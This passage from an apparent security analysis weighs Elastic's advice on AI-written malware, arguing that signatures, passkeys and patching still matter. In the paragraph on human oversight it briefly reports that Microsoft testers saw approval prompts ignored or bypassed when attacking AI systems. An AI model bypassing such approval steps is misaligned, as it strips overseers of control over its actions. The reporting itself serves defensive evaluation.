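In its press release, Elastic recommends automation with human oversight, stronger browser defences and stronger identity checks. In the executive summary, it also advises customers to rely less on static signatures and more on behavioural analysis and AI-driven detection.

Elastic suggests securing browser extensions and watching more closely for attempts to steal credentials. This advice is just as good whether a person or an LLM wrote the infostealer, because the stolen cookies are equally useful to a thief.

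Most of the advice on identity doesn't depend on AI either. Coker quotes Microsoft on the identity-system weaknesses its own testers exploit: "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI." The usual problem is that accounts have too much access. Microsoft still counts passkeys and other sign-in methods that resist phishing among the best safeguards. AI matters more for Elastic's suggestion to check who people are. Markovic reports that it helps impostors with forged documents, fluent writing, accents and a believable online history. That is a reason to worry about AI-assisted fraud, which has little to do with generic malware.

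Relying less on signatures made sense before LLMs, and it makes more sense now that AI can easily rewrite malware. Signatures are still worth keeping because they stop known files before they run, which spares analysts the more difficult alerts that would follow.

Of the recommendations, automation depends most on how much malware there is and how fast attackers work. AI may increase both, but a company with three times as many alerts needs help whatever the cause. Human oversight also has limits. According to Microsoft's digest, the company's testers saw approval prompts ignored or bypassed when they attacked AI systems that required a person's approval for certain actions. A tired analyst with 150 alerts to approve may not provide much oversight either.

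Elastic's three numbered recommendations don't mention patching software promptly, which is also worth recommending. Markovic reports that attacks on public-facing applications accounted for 24% of the intrusions Microsoft's responders investigated, up from 15% a year earlier.

### Can only algorithms answer algorithms?

The single signature in Hortea and colleagues' experiment matched 200 AI-written variants without any AI, and an installed patch closes a flaw whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. The Brandsit article's claim that only defensive algorithms can answer offensive ones is therefore too strong if it means that defenders need AI. If "algorithms" includes tools like the signature scanners of the 1990s, the claim is true of nearly all computer security.

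AI helps defenders where people can't keep up. *Trident*'s second opinions removed 85% of the false alarms, and Microsoft argues that the same capabilities that speed up attackers can let defenders work continuously. But Bob got into Alice's company because he needed only her password to log in. If the company had required a passkey instead, he couldn't have logged in with the password, even if the infostealer had got past every security product on her laptop.
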